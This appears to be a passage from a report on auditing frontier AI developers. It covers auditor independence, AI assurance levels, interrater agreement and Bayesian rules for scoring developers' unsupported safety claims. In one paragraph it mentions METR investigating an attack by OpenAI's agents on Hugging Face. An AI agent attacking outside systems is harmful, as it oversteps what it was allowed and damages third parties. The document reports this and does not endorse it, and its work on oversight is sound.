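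Some weaker evidence exists on individual parts of the new scheme. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the scheme rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, although the plants had been getting cleaner. In the usual scheme, audit firms also reported more accurately after a college had recently checked one of their clients, apparently because they realised that a check could happen anywhere.

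The reform was cheap. Duflo and colleagues estimated the extra cost at about $400 per plant per year for proper audits and $180 for the repeat measurements, not counting anything the plants spent on reducing pollution.

### What may not carry over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Even within Gujarat, they expected the reform to matter less for the largest plants, because those plants' auditors are mostly non-profit institutions with reputations to protect and less need to win business. They had no data on those audits. But METR resembles those institutions more than it resembles a small audit firm selling cheap reports, so there may be less bias to remove from its work.

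The colleges could also take a second numerical reading from the same chimney. An AI assessor can similarly check a test score by rerunning the test on the saved model. But no instrument can measure whether a safety group could have stopped a launch, so a second assessor would have to check the first one's judgement against their own.

AI evaluators are also unlikely to invent readings as crudely as some of Gujarat's auditors did. They are more likely to leave out an awkward question, accept a short deadline or choose mild wording. Repeating the measurements would confirm every number in such a report without revealing these problems.

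Honest reports mattered in Gujarat because the regulator acted on bad results. In the year before the experiment, about one in ten of the plants that filed audits had their water or electricity cut off. Under the White House accord, the audit reports go to a committee of the developer's board. An honest auditor might make little difference there unless someone outside the company also reads the report and can act on it.

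Random assignment would also be harder for AI, because few organisations can test a model for biological risks, whereas Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms. Still, even choosing by lot among four qualified evaluators would stop a developer from picking the most lenient. If the developers in the accord choose and pay their own auditors, they will be using the arrangement that produced Gujarat's false reports. Reputation may protect AI audits from the same result, but nobody has tested that.

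### How software appraisal supervised its appraisers

Clients have always paid for their own software appraisals, but the Software Engineering Institute, and later the CMMI Institute, tried to control who could lead an appraisal and to check the work afterwards.

Some of the rules about conflicts of interest were simple. Hayes (2007) tells appraisers in the slides *Appraisal Program Quality Report*, "Do not appraise your own work", and adds that anyone who wrote an organisation's process cannot appraise it. Other questions were still open twenty years after the first method appeared. Hayes asks how much coaching an appraiser can give before it creates a conflict of interest, and whether someone who has run several informal appraisals for a client can still be objective in the formal one. These questions matter for AI because a developer may reasonably want an evaluator's advice before a formal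 audit, and the evaluator may reasonably want to be paid for it.

The institute also audited appraisals. *Strengthening SCAMPI Credibility* (Hayes, 2006) describes staff reviewing the paperwork for unusual trends, following up with appraisers and their clients, and taking corrective action. People could report ethical problems through a hotline. Reviewing paperwork is a weak check on an appraiser who has agreed not to look closely, because that appraiser also writes the paperwork. By 2007 the institute was planning more visits. It had found visits after an appraisal "very challenging", so auditors would now attend during appraisals, some chosen at random and some because of a particular concern.

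An observer must also watch new lead appraisers at work before they are certified. Under CMMI Institute's *CMMI® Certification* (2025), the institute appoints the observer, and candidates may not request a particular one. Candidates must not belong to the unit they appraise or have helped create its processes, and the executive who sponsors the appraisal should not be the candidate's boss. The observer can ask to see the organisation's documents to judge whether the candidate has read them correctly. If the organisation refuses, the observation cannot go ahead.

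The observation tests competence well but honesty poorly, because almost anyone will follow the rules while the examiner is in the room, and the client pays for later appraisals that no observer may attend.

Licences may not be enough to keep assessors honest. Auditors under Gujarat's usual scheme filed false reports even though the regulator could strike them off for it. They also needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The random visits are the software rule closest to what changed in Gujarat, but an institute auditor watches how the appraiser works and does not produce a second rating to compare with the first.

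An AI audit scheme could, at almost no cost, copy the practice of appointing an observer and the ban on people appraising their own work. It should also have a second team repeat some of the checks.

### What an auditor can stop taking on trust

An auditor's independence is of little use if the auditor has to take the developer's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. A very thorough audit can conclude that a developer's safeguards are poor, so the level does not rate the developer.

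| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can now check | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with access to versions of one system and some internal information | Whether standard tests reveal dangerous capabilities, and whether basic safeguards fail | The developer's statements about its practices are true |
| 2, moderate | Several months, with samples of logs, decision records and interviews | Whether the developer ran the tests it describes, followed its release procedure, and deployed the model it tested | The samples are representative, and the developer is not actively deceiving the auditor |
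| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Whether there are large undisclosed training runs or serious misstatements | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with checks on the computer hardware and short-notice inspections | Whether the developer is deliberately hiding even fairly small runs or systems | Nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks |

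The appraiser who examined the launch on 20 May worked at roughly the second level, since the work involved logs, minutes and an interview. But it covered only one launch, and Brundage and colleagues want the second level to cover the company's practices more broadly. A developer might run its main product carefully while staff use a less guarded version with more permissions. An auditor who saw only the product could wrongly conclude that the whole company is careful.

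In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already work at the first level, and could reach the second by the middle of the year if companies invested in secure access and common methods. They considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible at that time, but thought heavy investment might make the third possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027. They recommend the first level as a minimum for developers of advanced AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

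By one very uncertain estimate, a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a company with billions in revenue. Developers would probably find it harder to give outsiders the access these audits require.

The requirements for independence also become stricter with each level. At the first level, auditors disclose their conflicts of interest. At the second, they also publish the terms of the work, and people who move between a developer and an auditor have to wait before working on an audit. At the third, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit. It would make sense to apply that last rule at the second level too, because auditors there still assume that the developer isn't deceiving them, and being paid by the developer makes it too easy to accept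 that assumption.

Longer audits bring a different risk. A lead auditor who spends years inside a company will understand it better, but will also make friends there and may come to share its view of what is normal. Gujarat's three-year limit was meant to reduce this risk. Brundage and colleagues would use several auditors at the third level and have an oversight body inspect the audit itself.

Brundage and colleagues say that if a developer refuses an auditor's request for a record without good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it contains, as financial auditors sometimes do. Without such a rule, a developer with something to hide would do better by refusing than by cooperating.

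### Ties among today's evaluators

For its 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked developers about their ties to their outside evaluators. This is a sensible addition because "independently tested" can describe very different arrangements. But the answers are also self-reports, and developers benefit if their evaluators look independent. A grader should ask the evaluator the same questions: who paid, who could stop publication, whether anyone on the team owns shares in the developer, and whether the evaluator also sells advice to the developer. The grader should then check whether the two sets of answers differ.

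Public graders can also have ties to the developers they grade. SaferAI helped write G42's safety framework and then ranked it third out of twelve. The rule in Hayes's slides would have barred SaferAI from appraising G42.

SaferAI disclosed its connection to G42 and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check whether it was generous. Even if it was not, G42's score is weaker evidence of safety than the same score earned without SaferAI's advice. A company that takes that advice will write a framework that covers what SaferAI looks for, and a fair grader using SaferAI's criteria would then give it a good score. SaferAI could have avoided the problem by asking another group to score G42's framework.

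A more serious dispute concerns the staff an evaluator talks to. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, but did not say what the information was. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

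Three researchers dismissed by OpenAI accuse the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak says he was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He says that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. The three fear that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

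Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company that invites an evaluator in isn't obliged to let staff share everything with the evaluator, and people with good intentions can break a reasonable policy. A company could also use a vague policy to get rid of people who were too frank. To settle the question, someone would need to see the researchers' messages to METR and the policy as it stood when they sent them.

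METR published its report on the attack in late August, before the dismissals, so the dismissals give no reason to doubt it. Their effect on later evaluations is more worrying, because an engineer who has read about the case may now refer an evaluator's questions to the legal department, even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. Before starting, an evaluator should therefore agree with the developer in writing on what staff may share and with whom. The agreement should also say that nobody will be punished for answering the evaluator's questions within those limits.

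### The case for insiders

A developer could reply that concern for independence favours assessors who know less. Its own staff know which tests failed, which logs are unreliable and which policy everyone ignores. An outsider with three weeks and a list of questions will miss much of this and may misread what they do see.

Assessors with ties to a developer may know things that independent assessors don't. In the British aircraft study, the insider judged quality assurance more generously than the outsider did, perhaps because the insider knew more. METR, which depended on Anthropic for access, found an error in the company's staff survey that public graders, who had no such ties, could not have seen.

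For some claims, a reader should prefer a well-informed assessor with ties to the developer over an independent one who has seen only published documents. For example, if the question is whether tests finished before a launch, a paid evaluator who has seen dated logs is a better source than a grader who has read only the developer's framework. This assumes that the contract lets the evaluator publish a bad result.

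Insiders can find and explain the records, and an outsider can then decide what they prove and set the rating. If an insider says a practice is better than the records suggest, the outsider can ask for another record. If nobody can produce one, the insider's statement should count as an affirmation.

Whether the insider's judgement is favourable also matters. The aircraft company's chief systems designer, who was the harsher judge of maintenance, had no obvious reason to make the company look bad. An internal team's report that a developer's monitoring failed deserves more weight than a report that it works. An appraiser should therefore ask to see internal audits that the developer never meant to publish, particularly the unfavourable ones.

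### Measuring how often assessors agree

Even assessors with no ties to the developer may interpret the same evidence differently. If one would rate a practice "largely implemented" and another "partially implemented", the developer's rating depends on which one does the assessment. Interrater agreement measures how often assessors who see the same evidence give the same rating, corrected for chance.

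The correction is necessary because two assessors who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time without reading anything. The usual measure is kappa, introduced by the psychologist Jacob Cohen in 1960:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two assessors each judge whether the evidence supports 100 claims by a developer:

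| | Second assessor: supported | Second assessor: not supported |
|---|---|---|
| First assessor: supported | 70 | 10 |
| First assessor: not supported | 10 | 10 |

The two assessors agree on 80 of the 100 claims, but chance could account for much of that agreement because each of them said "supported" 80 times. If they had given out those verdicts at random, they would both have said "supported" for about 64 claims (0.8 × 0.8 × 100) and "not supported" for about 4 (0.2 × 0.2 × 100). Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

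The low figure reflects a real problem, because the assessors agreed on only ten of the 30 claims that at least one of them doubted. Anyone using the audit to find where the developer falls short would get quite a different list from each assessor.

Kappa also depends on the mix of claims. If the assessors had both said "supported" for 40 claims and "not supported" for another 40, with 20 disagreements as before, they would still agree on 80%. But chance agreement would be only 50%, so kappa would be 0.60. A study should therefore publish the table as well as the kappa. If the scale has several steps, readers should also check whether the study used weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and so is not comparable with simple kappa.

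### What the software trials found

The aircraft study calculated kappa for each of its 15 processes, but its pairs of assessors rated only 21 process instances. An instance is one process as carried out by one project, so most processes had only one. A low kappa for maintenance could mean that assessors generally find maintenance hard to rate, or only that two assessors disagreed about one project.

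El Emam later used a larger set of ratings from the same trials, covering 70 process instances in 19 projects at seven European organisations. In *Benchmarking Kappa* (1999), he suggests treating kappa values below 0.45 as poor, aiming for at least 0.62, and treating anything above 0.78 as excellent. By that standard, the imaginary assessors with 80% agreement had a poor kappa.

Those thresholds are based on the agreement software assessors achieved in practice, so an assessor can use them to compare a result with other assessments, but not to work out how much agreement a particular decision needs. A kappa of 0.62 might be enough for deciding where a software team should improve, but it would leave a lot of disagreement for a regulator deciding whether a developer had broken the law.

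The SPICE research also suggested that clear definitions and fewer rating steps raise agreement, but this does not make assessors' ties to developers harmless. Clear definitions help honest assessors agree, but many of Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers even though they had a precise legal limit and a standard method of measurement.

Organizations that grade AI developers could easily measure how much their reviewers agree. The Future of Life Institute, for example, could publish each reviewer's grades anonymously, or at least a kappa statistic for each domain. A C+ that every reviewer gave would deserve more weight than a C+ that averaged an A and a D.

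### When assessors agree and are wrong

If two assessors rate the same practice differently, at least one of them must be wrong, but they may both be wrong even when they agree. If each Gujarat plant had hired two auditors, both would probably have reported particulates just below the limit, and at about half the plants both would have been wrong.

Even honest assessors can make the same mistake. The aircraft company's two assessors sat through the same interviews, so well-coached staff could have misled them both. Assessors who learned from the same teacher may share a blind spot, such as accepting a signature as proof that someone read the results.

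A stricter test is to have two teams collect evidence separately. They will usually agree less, because they will choose different projects and interview different people. But their agreement will be more informative, since an error in one team's documents won't automatically appear in the other's.

Testing whether assessors are accurate requires comparing their ratings with a known answer. The Gujarat colleges provided one by repeating the measurements. For AI, a government institute or a university that takes no work from developers could repeat a random fifth of an auditor's checks, without saying in advance which ones. This would work for test scores, dates, access lists and model fingerprints.

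Duflo and colleagues also mention a proposal by the economist Rahman, in which the person in charge secretly changes something to see whether the monitor reports it. For example, a shop owner might put an extra $20 in the till to see whether the cashier mentions it. Duflo and colleagues thought this impractical for pollution, since the regulator would have to encourage some plants to pollute more.

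A body that certifies AI auditors could test candidates by giving each of them the same practice file on an invented launch, with faults planted in it. For example, two of the twelve tests might have used an older version of the model, and one page of minutes might have been written a month late. If nine out of ten candidates pass the file as complete, they agree with each other but have missed the faults, so they are not ready to audit. The body would have to keep writing new files, because candidates would soon tell each other where the faults were.

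## Turning evidence into a score

Even a skilled and independent assessor usually ends up with documents from the developer for some practices, only its statements for others, and nothing for the rest. Anyone scoring this evidence has to decide how much credit to give an unsupported statement.

### Four rules for an unsupported statement

Suppose each practice is worth one point, and a developer earns the point by producing documents that show the practice exists. If the developer says the practice exists but provides no documents, a grader could award the full point, no points, at most half a point, or a fraction of a point equal to the probability that the practice exists.

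The best argument for full credit is that it gets developers to make public statements that employees, customers and prosecutors can hold them to. The rule also takes little work to apply, and graders will apply it in the same way. It is accurate if developers hardly ever claim practices they lack, which might become true if prosecutors strictly enforced the laws against false statements.

Giving no credit for an unproven claim puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the records. A developer that follows the practice can usually earn the point by producing a document it already has, and no developer can raise its score just by claiming to follow the practice. This approach suits decisions in which a wrong "yes" would be harmful, such as whether a hospital should rely on a model. Its weakness is that many readers will take a zero to mean "no practice" when the grader means "no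 proof".

The half-point cap on testimony resembles SCAMPI's rule that a practice supported only by affirmations can be rated no higher than "partially implemented." The Software Engineering Institute did not convert SCAMPI ratings into fractions, so half a point is a convention. The cap gives testimony some value but stops a developer from earning a high score on testimony alone. Graders can apply it without statistics, and they can give a vague statement less than half a point.

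Under the probability rule, the total is the expected number of practices that exist, which later audits can test. If a grader gives 0.6 to each of a hundred statements, auditors should find the practice behind about sixty of them. The rule also requires the grader to state how often developers claim practices they lack. Nobody has measured this rate for AI developers, so for now the grader has to guess.

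### Working out the probability

Imagine 200 developers, 100 with a certain practice and 100 without it. Suppose 95% of those with the practice say they have it, and so do 60% of those without it. These percentages are invented, like all the others in the calculations below.

Then 155 developers make the statement, 95 of them truthfully, so the probability that a developer making it has the practice is 95 ÷ 155, or 61%. Of the 45 developers that say nothing, five have the practice, or 11%.

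The general formula comes from Bayes' rule. In the lines below, P means probability and the vertical bar means "given":

P(practice | evidence) = P(evidence | practice) × P(practice) ÷ P(evidence)

P(no practice | evidence) = P(evidence | no practice) × P(no practice) ÷ P(evidence)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(evidence) and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

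The prior odds are the odds that the practice exists before anyone looks at the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the practice exists than if it does not. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. A prior probability of 50% means prior odds of 1, so the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio. For a statement, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or 1.58, which gives a probability of 1.58 ÷ 2.58, or 61%. For silence, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 0.125, which gives a probability of 11%.

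Now suppose the grader asks everyone who made the statement for a dated record. 80% of those with the practice can produce one, and 10% of those without it can produce something that passes for one. A record is therefore eight times as likely if the practice exists, so producing one raises the odds to 1.58 × 8, or 12.7, a probability of 93%.

The score also depends on whether anyone has asked the developer for a record of the practice. Among the developers that made the statement, 19 with the practice and 54 without it have no record to show. If a developer is asked and has no record, the probability that it has the practice is therefore 19 ÷ 73, or 26%. If nobody has asked, the probability is 61%. Public graders who work from websites usually haven't asked, whereas auditors have.

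A grader could avoid most of the guessing if auditors checked a random sample of bare statements. If they found the practice in place for 30 of 40 statements, a similar statement would score about 0.75, without anyone estimating a prior or a likelihood ratio. The sample would have to contain the same kind of statement as the one being graded, because developers may be much more truthful about publishing test results than about giving a safety group the power to stop a launch.

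People who assess safety arguments use similar reasoning. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for justifying claims about complex systems, holds that evidence must both support a claim and distinguish it from its negation. By this test, a glossy description of a safety team is poor evidence, because a developer with a weak team would publish one too.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this approach to structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough, and warns that a final probability can be high mainly because the prior was high. Suppose an assessor is already 90% sure that a developer ran a common test, and the developer's bare statement raises that to 93%. For a second developer, the assessor starts at 50% and reaches 93% after seeing both a statement and a document. A reader who saw only the two final probabilities could not tell that the first developer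 had supplied almost no evidence and the second a good deal.

### Sources that copy one another

The formula is easy to misuse when several sources report the same practice. Suppose a developer's framework describes a practice, a scorecard quotes the framework, and a news article quotes the scorecard. The probability that the statement is true is still 61%, because the scorecard and the article would have repeated it whether or not it was true. A grader who applied the ratio of 1.58 once for each source would get odds of about 4 and wrongly conclude that the probability is 80%.

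The ratio for a second source should compare how probable its report is if the developer follows the practice with how probable it is if the developer doesn't, given the first source's report. If the second source only copies the first, the ratio is 1, so it adds no evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* makes the same point in terms of surprise, stating that a second piece of evidence adds more the more it differs from the first.

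Published scorecards need this correction. The Future of Life Institute drew on SaferAI's evidence for its domain on safety frameworks, so if both give a developer credit for the same sentence, a reader should count the sentence once. Similarly, a training slide that paraphrases an internal policy adds little evidence to the policy itself, while a cloud provider's invoice for the test runs would add much more.

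### Two developers and ten practices

Developer A says it carries out nine of ten practices and has documents for three of them. Developer B says it carries out six and has documents for all six. Nobody has yet asked A for the missing documents, and the grader counts the ten practices equally.

| Rule | Stated and documented | Stated only | Silent | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
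| Full credit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| No credit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Cap at half | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Probability, if 60% of developers without a practice claim it | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Probability, if 90% of them claim it | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 6.1 | 6.7 |

Under the fourth rule, with 60% of developers without a practice claiming it, the sums are:

A: (3 × 0.927) + (6 × 0.613) + (1 × 0.111) = 2.78 + 3.68 + 0.11 = 6.57

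B: (6 × 0.927) + (4 × 0.111) = 5.56 + 0.44 = 6.00

If 90% of them claim it, the ratio for a statement falls to 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or 1.06, and the ratio for silence rises to 0.05 ÷ 0.10, or 0.5. The same sums then give:

A: (3 × 0.894) + (6 × 0.514) + (1 × 0.333) = 2.68 + 3.08 + 0.33 = 6.10

B: (6 × 0.894) + (4 × 0.333) = 5.36 + 1.33 = 6.70

The order reverses partly because A's six bare statements are now worth less, but mostly because B's silence looks less suspicious when almost every developer without a practice claims to have it. With these numbers, A and B tie when about 78% of developers without a practice claim it.

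The prior matters just as much as the rate of false claims. If only 20% of developers have a typical practice, B leads by 4.7 to 4.0 even when 60% of those without it claim it. So the choice between A and B depends on both numbers, and nobody knows either of them.

The decision also depends on whether anyone asks for evidence. If an auditor asks A to support its six bare statements and A can't produce any of the records, each statement drops to 26%. A's total falls to 4.5 and B is clearly ahead, although neither company's practices have changed. A grader would therefore learn more from an afternoon of requesting documents than from a long argument about the right prior.

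A's score of 6.6 also averages quite different possibilities. All six of its undocumented practices may exist if careful safety staff wrote its statements, but perhaps none does if the marketing department wrote them. A's true total could easily be near 3 or near 9. There is much less doubt about B's six documented practices.

The cap produces a tie in this example, which may be the most sensible result given how little the grader knows. The probability rule gives a similar result when the prior is 50% and bare statements provide almost no evidence. But the cap sets scores too high for a practice that few developers have, and too low where developers rarely make false claims.

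### What each rule rewards

A score also changes what developers do, because they can see how to raise it. The table compares the points a developer gains by claiming a practice it had not disclosed with the points it then gains by adding documents.

| Rule | Gain from making the claim | Further gain from documenting it |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit | 1 | 0 |
| No credit | 0 | 1 |
| Cap at half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
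| Probability, 60% claim it without having it | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Probability, 90% claim it without having it | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Full credit gives a developer no reason to produce documents and rewards it for claiming everything. No credit has the best incentives of the four, since only documents count. The first version of the probability rule rewards talking more than documenting. Developers would presumably respond by claiming more, including practices they lack, and the share doing so could climb from 60% towards 90%. If the grader noticed and updated the numbers, the rule would then reward documents more than talk, but otherwise it would give too much credit to empty statements.

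### Why counting silence against developers can force disclosure

The economists Grossman and Milgrom each argued in 1981 that silence should count as bad news, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews later work on the argument. If buyers can verify whatever a seller discloses, and disclosure costs nothing, then every seller except possibly the worst will disclose, a process economists call unravelling.

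Suppose five developers carry out 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 of the ten practices. Readers know this spread but not which developer is which, so at first they assume that a developer that hasn't published its record carries out the average number, 6. The developers with 8 and 10 would look better than that if they published, so they do. The average among the other three is then 4, so the developer with 6 publishes too. The average for the last two is 3, so the developer with 4 publishes. Readers now know that the one developer that hasn't published carries out only 2.

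This can happen without a law, which makes it attractive to public graders with no legal power. They only need readers to keep asking what a developer has left out. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) opens with everyday cases, such as a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model costs less over its lifetime. A sensible buyer would wonder which comparisons are missing. A reader of a system card can similarly ask which dangerous-capability tests it leaves out.

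The argument applies to documents but not to unsupported statements, because developers in the example above can withhold their records but cannot forge them. If they could just announce a number, the developer with 2 practices would announce 10. No developer would stay silent, but readers would learn nothing. A grader who penalises silence but gives full credit for unsupported statements would therefore encourage the claims that deserve the least trust.

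### Where the argument fails

Unravelling often does not happen even when disclosures are verifiable. Dranove and Jin list eight conditions behind the simple unravelling result, and several of them probably do not hold for AI developers.

To disclose its safety practices, a developer has to find the records, remove secrets and pay lawyers to read them. Only developers above some level of quality find this worthwhile, so a silent developer may be mediocre rather than the worst. A small developer could also be silent because it has nobody to prepare the documents.

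Readers may not be suspicious enough when a developer doesn't mention a safety practice. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested how people interpret silence in a simple game where one player had information and could reveal it to another player or withhold it. Players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many of the players receiving it judged silence too leniently unless they got repeated feedback. People who read safety documents seldom get such feedback, because they rarely find out whether a silent developer lacked the practice. A grader can help by scoring silence explicitly, so that readers don't have to interpret it themselves.

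A seller that must disclose what it knows about its product may prefer to know less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish them all. An AI developer that loses points for every alarming test result has the same reason to test less. The grader can reduce this problem by listing the expected tests in advance and deducting more points for a missing test than for a worrying result that the developer handled properly.

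Even the best developers may choose not to publish their safety records. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers. None wanted to publicise long-term harm, even if some brands were less harmful than others, because the subject put customers off the whole industry. An AI developer with relatively few security incidents might keep its figures private for the same reason. Another might withhold good figures this year because it worries that people will expect equally good ones next year, when the results could be worse.

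The simple argument also assumes that quality has a single dimension. When it has several, sellers may improve whatever the grader measures and neglect the rest. For example, hospitals whose death rates are published may avoid the sickest patients. A developer with ten practices to document would probably start with the ones that take the least work. The grader should therefore give more weight to practices that matter more for safety and change some of the detailed questions from year to year.

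### Candour and justified secrecy

All four rules can put an honest developer at a disadvantage. If a company admits that it doesn't carry out a practice, the probability that it does is close to zero, so it scores nothing under any rule. A company that also lacks the practice but doesn't say so gets 0.11 under the probability rule, or 0.33 if most developers without the practice claim it. OpenAI, for example, would lose points for its admission about the workloads it paused, while a more secretive rival would keep them.

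The grader should not give points for a practice that does not exist, but an admission can reasonably make the developer's other statements more believable. Suppose a developer's record of admitting gaps leads the grader to think it would falsely claim a missing practice 30% of the time instead of 60%. A bare statement from this developer would then have odds of 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2 to 1, which is a probability of 76%. Across five other bare statements, the developer would gain about 0.7 points in total, more than it lost by admitting the gap. The admission has to be damaging to count, since any company can confess to something trivial to look honest.

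Developers can also have good reasons to stay silent, for example about the details of how they guard their model weights. Wang and colleagues note that a company may also lack the authority to disclose information it has shared with governments or other companies. Suppose 50% of developers with strong weight security and 60% of those without it say nothing about their weight security. The likelihood ratio for silence is then 0.50 ÷ 0.60, and the probability that a silent developer has strong security is 45%, far above the 11% in the earlier example. A grader who applies the same penalty for silence to every practice will penalize developers too much on weight security and too little on practices they have little reason to hide, such as whistleblower policy.

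However, a developer can usually keep some information secret and disclose the rest. Wang and colleagues think companies can probably reveal more than they do without harming their finances, reputation or security. A developer that will neither publish a record nor show it to an assessor in confidence has a much weaker excuse, so the grader can fairly return to a harsher penalty.

### What to publish with the score

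A single number hides most of the information that a reader needs. A grader should therefore show the practice score, the strength of the evidence and the assessor's ties to the developer separately, and give a range for the score. For the two invented developers, the summary might look like this:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Documented / stated only / silent | 3 / 6 / 1 | 6 / 0 / 4 |
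| Practice score out of 10 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Range | 2.9 to 8.5 | 4.5 to 8.5 |
| Strength of evidence | Weak: documents for a third of its statements | Strong: documents for every statement |
| Assessor's ties | A chose and paid the assessor | A regulator chose the assessor, and a central fund paid |

The grader calculates each practice score with a prior of 50%, assuming that 60% of developers without a practice claim to have it. It then recalculates the score for all six combinations of a 20%, 50% or 80% prior with 60% or 90% of those developers making the claim. The range runs from the lowest result to the highest.

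The ranges are wide, mostly because of the prior, but they accurately reflect how little outsiders know. Both scores move together when the prior changes, so it is better to compare the developers within each combination than to rely on whether their ranges overlap. If both developers' documents get the same likelihood ratio of eight, A leads in two of the six combinations and B leads in four, once by less than a tenth of a point. The grader should say that the evidence doesn't support a ranking.

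The assessor's ties affect only the lower end of A's range. For the central score, the grader assumes that a document is eight times more likely if the practice exists. For the low end, the grader cuts this to four, because an assessor whom A chose and paid may have accepted weak documents. The cut lowers A's lowest result from 3.4 to 2.9. The grader should do some of the discounting as well as disclose the tie, because disclosure alone would not be enough. Dranove and Jin cite research by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, who argue that people discount advice from a biased source less than they should, and that advisers who have disclosed a conflict may feel freer to exaggerate.

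The grader should also ask how many outside assessments the developer commissioned and how many it published. Even if every assessor is unbiased, a developer that publishes only the most favorable of four reports will look better than it is.

This much detail might discourage developers from taking part. *Coarse Grades*, a theoretical study of certification, finds that a certifier can sometimes tell the public more by publishing less precise results. A mediocre firm is more willing to pay for certification if it will share a grade with better firms, and the information gained from extra participants can outweigh the detail lost. Under plausible conditions, the best scheme is pass or fail.

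The result applies best where a firm can avoid being graded. Public graders can score a developer from its published documents without its cooperation, so giving detailed scores is less risky for them. But they need cooperation for surveys and private records. A reasonable compromise is to put overall scores into two or three broad bands and still publish the evidence for each practice. Developers would then lose little by falling slightly behind a rival, and readers would be less tempted to treat 6.6 as better than 6.0.

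Some practices don't apply to every company. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring commitments to a company's role, since a promise to protect model weights makes little sense for a firm that mostly doesn't develop models. The grader should mark such a practice "not applicable", exclude it from the total, and publish the reason so that companies can't use the label to hide a weakness.

Ratings should also expire. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. A developer's testing score could lapse when it releases a major new model, while the score for its whistleblower policy could last longer, unless the company rewrites the policy or someone reports retaliation.

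Before publication, the developer should have a chance to correct mistakes. For outside assessments hosted by developers, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests giving the developer a limited time to point out factual errors and request the removal of sensitive details, while the evaluators keep editorial control. It also suggests a standard rating system for comparing developers, provided the assessments have similar scope and methods. In software appraisals in 2001, staff could also respond to preliminary findings with new evidence, but the Software Engineering Institute did not let them negotiate the wording or have a finding removed. If Developer A objects to its score, the grader should invite it to send the six missing documents.
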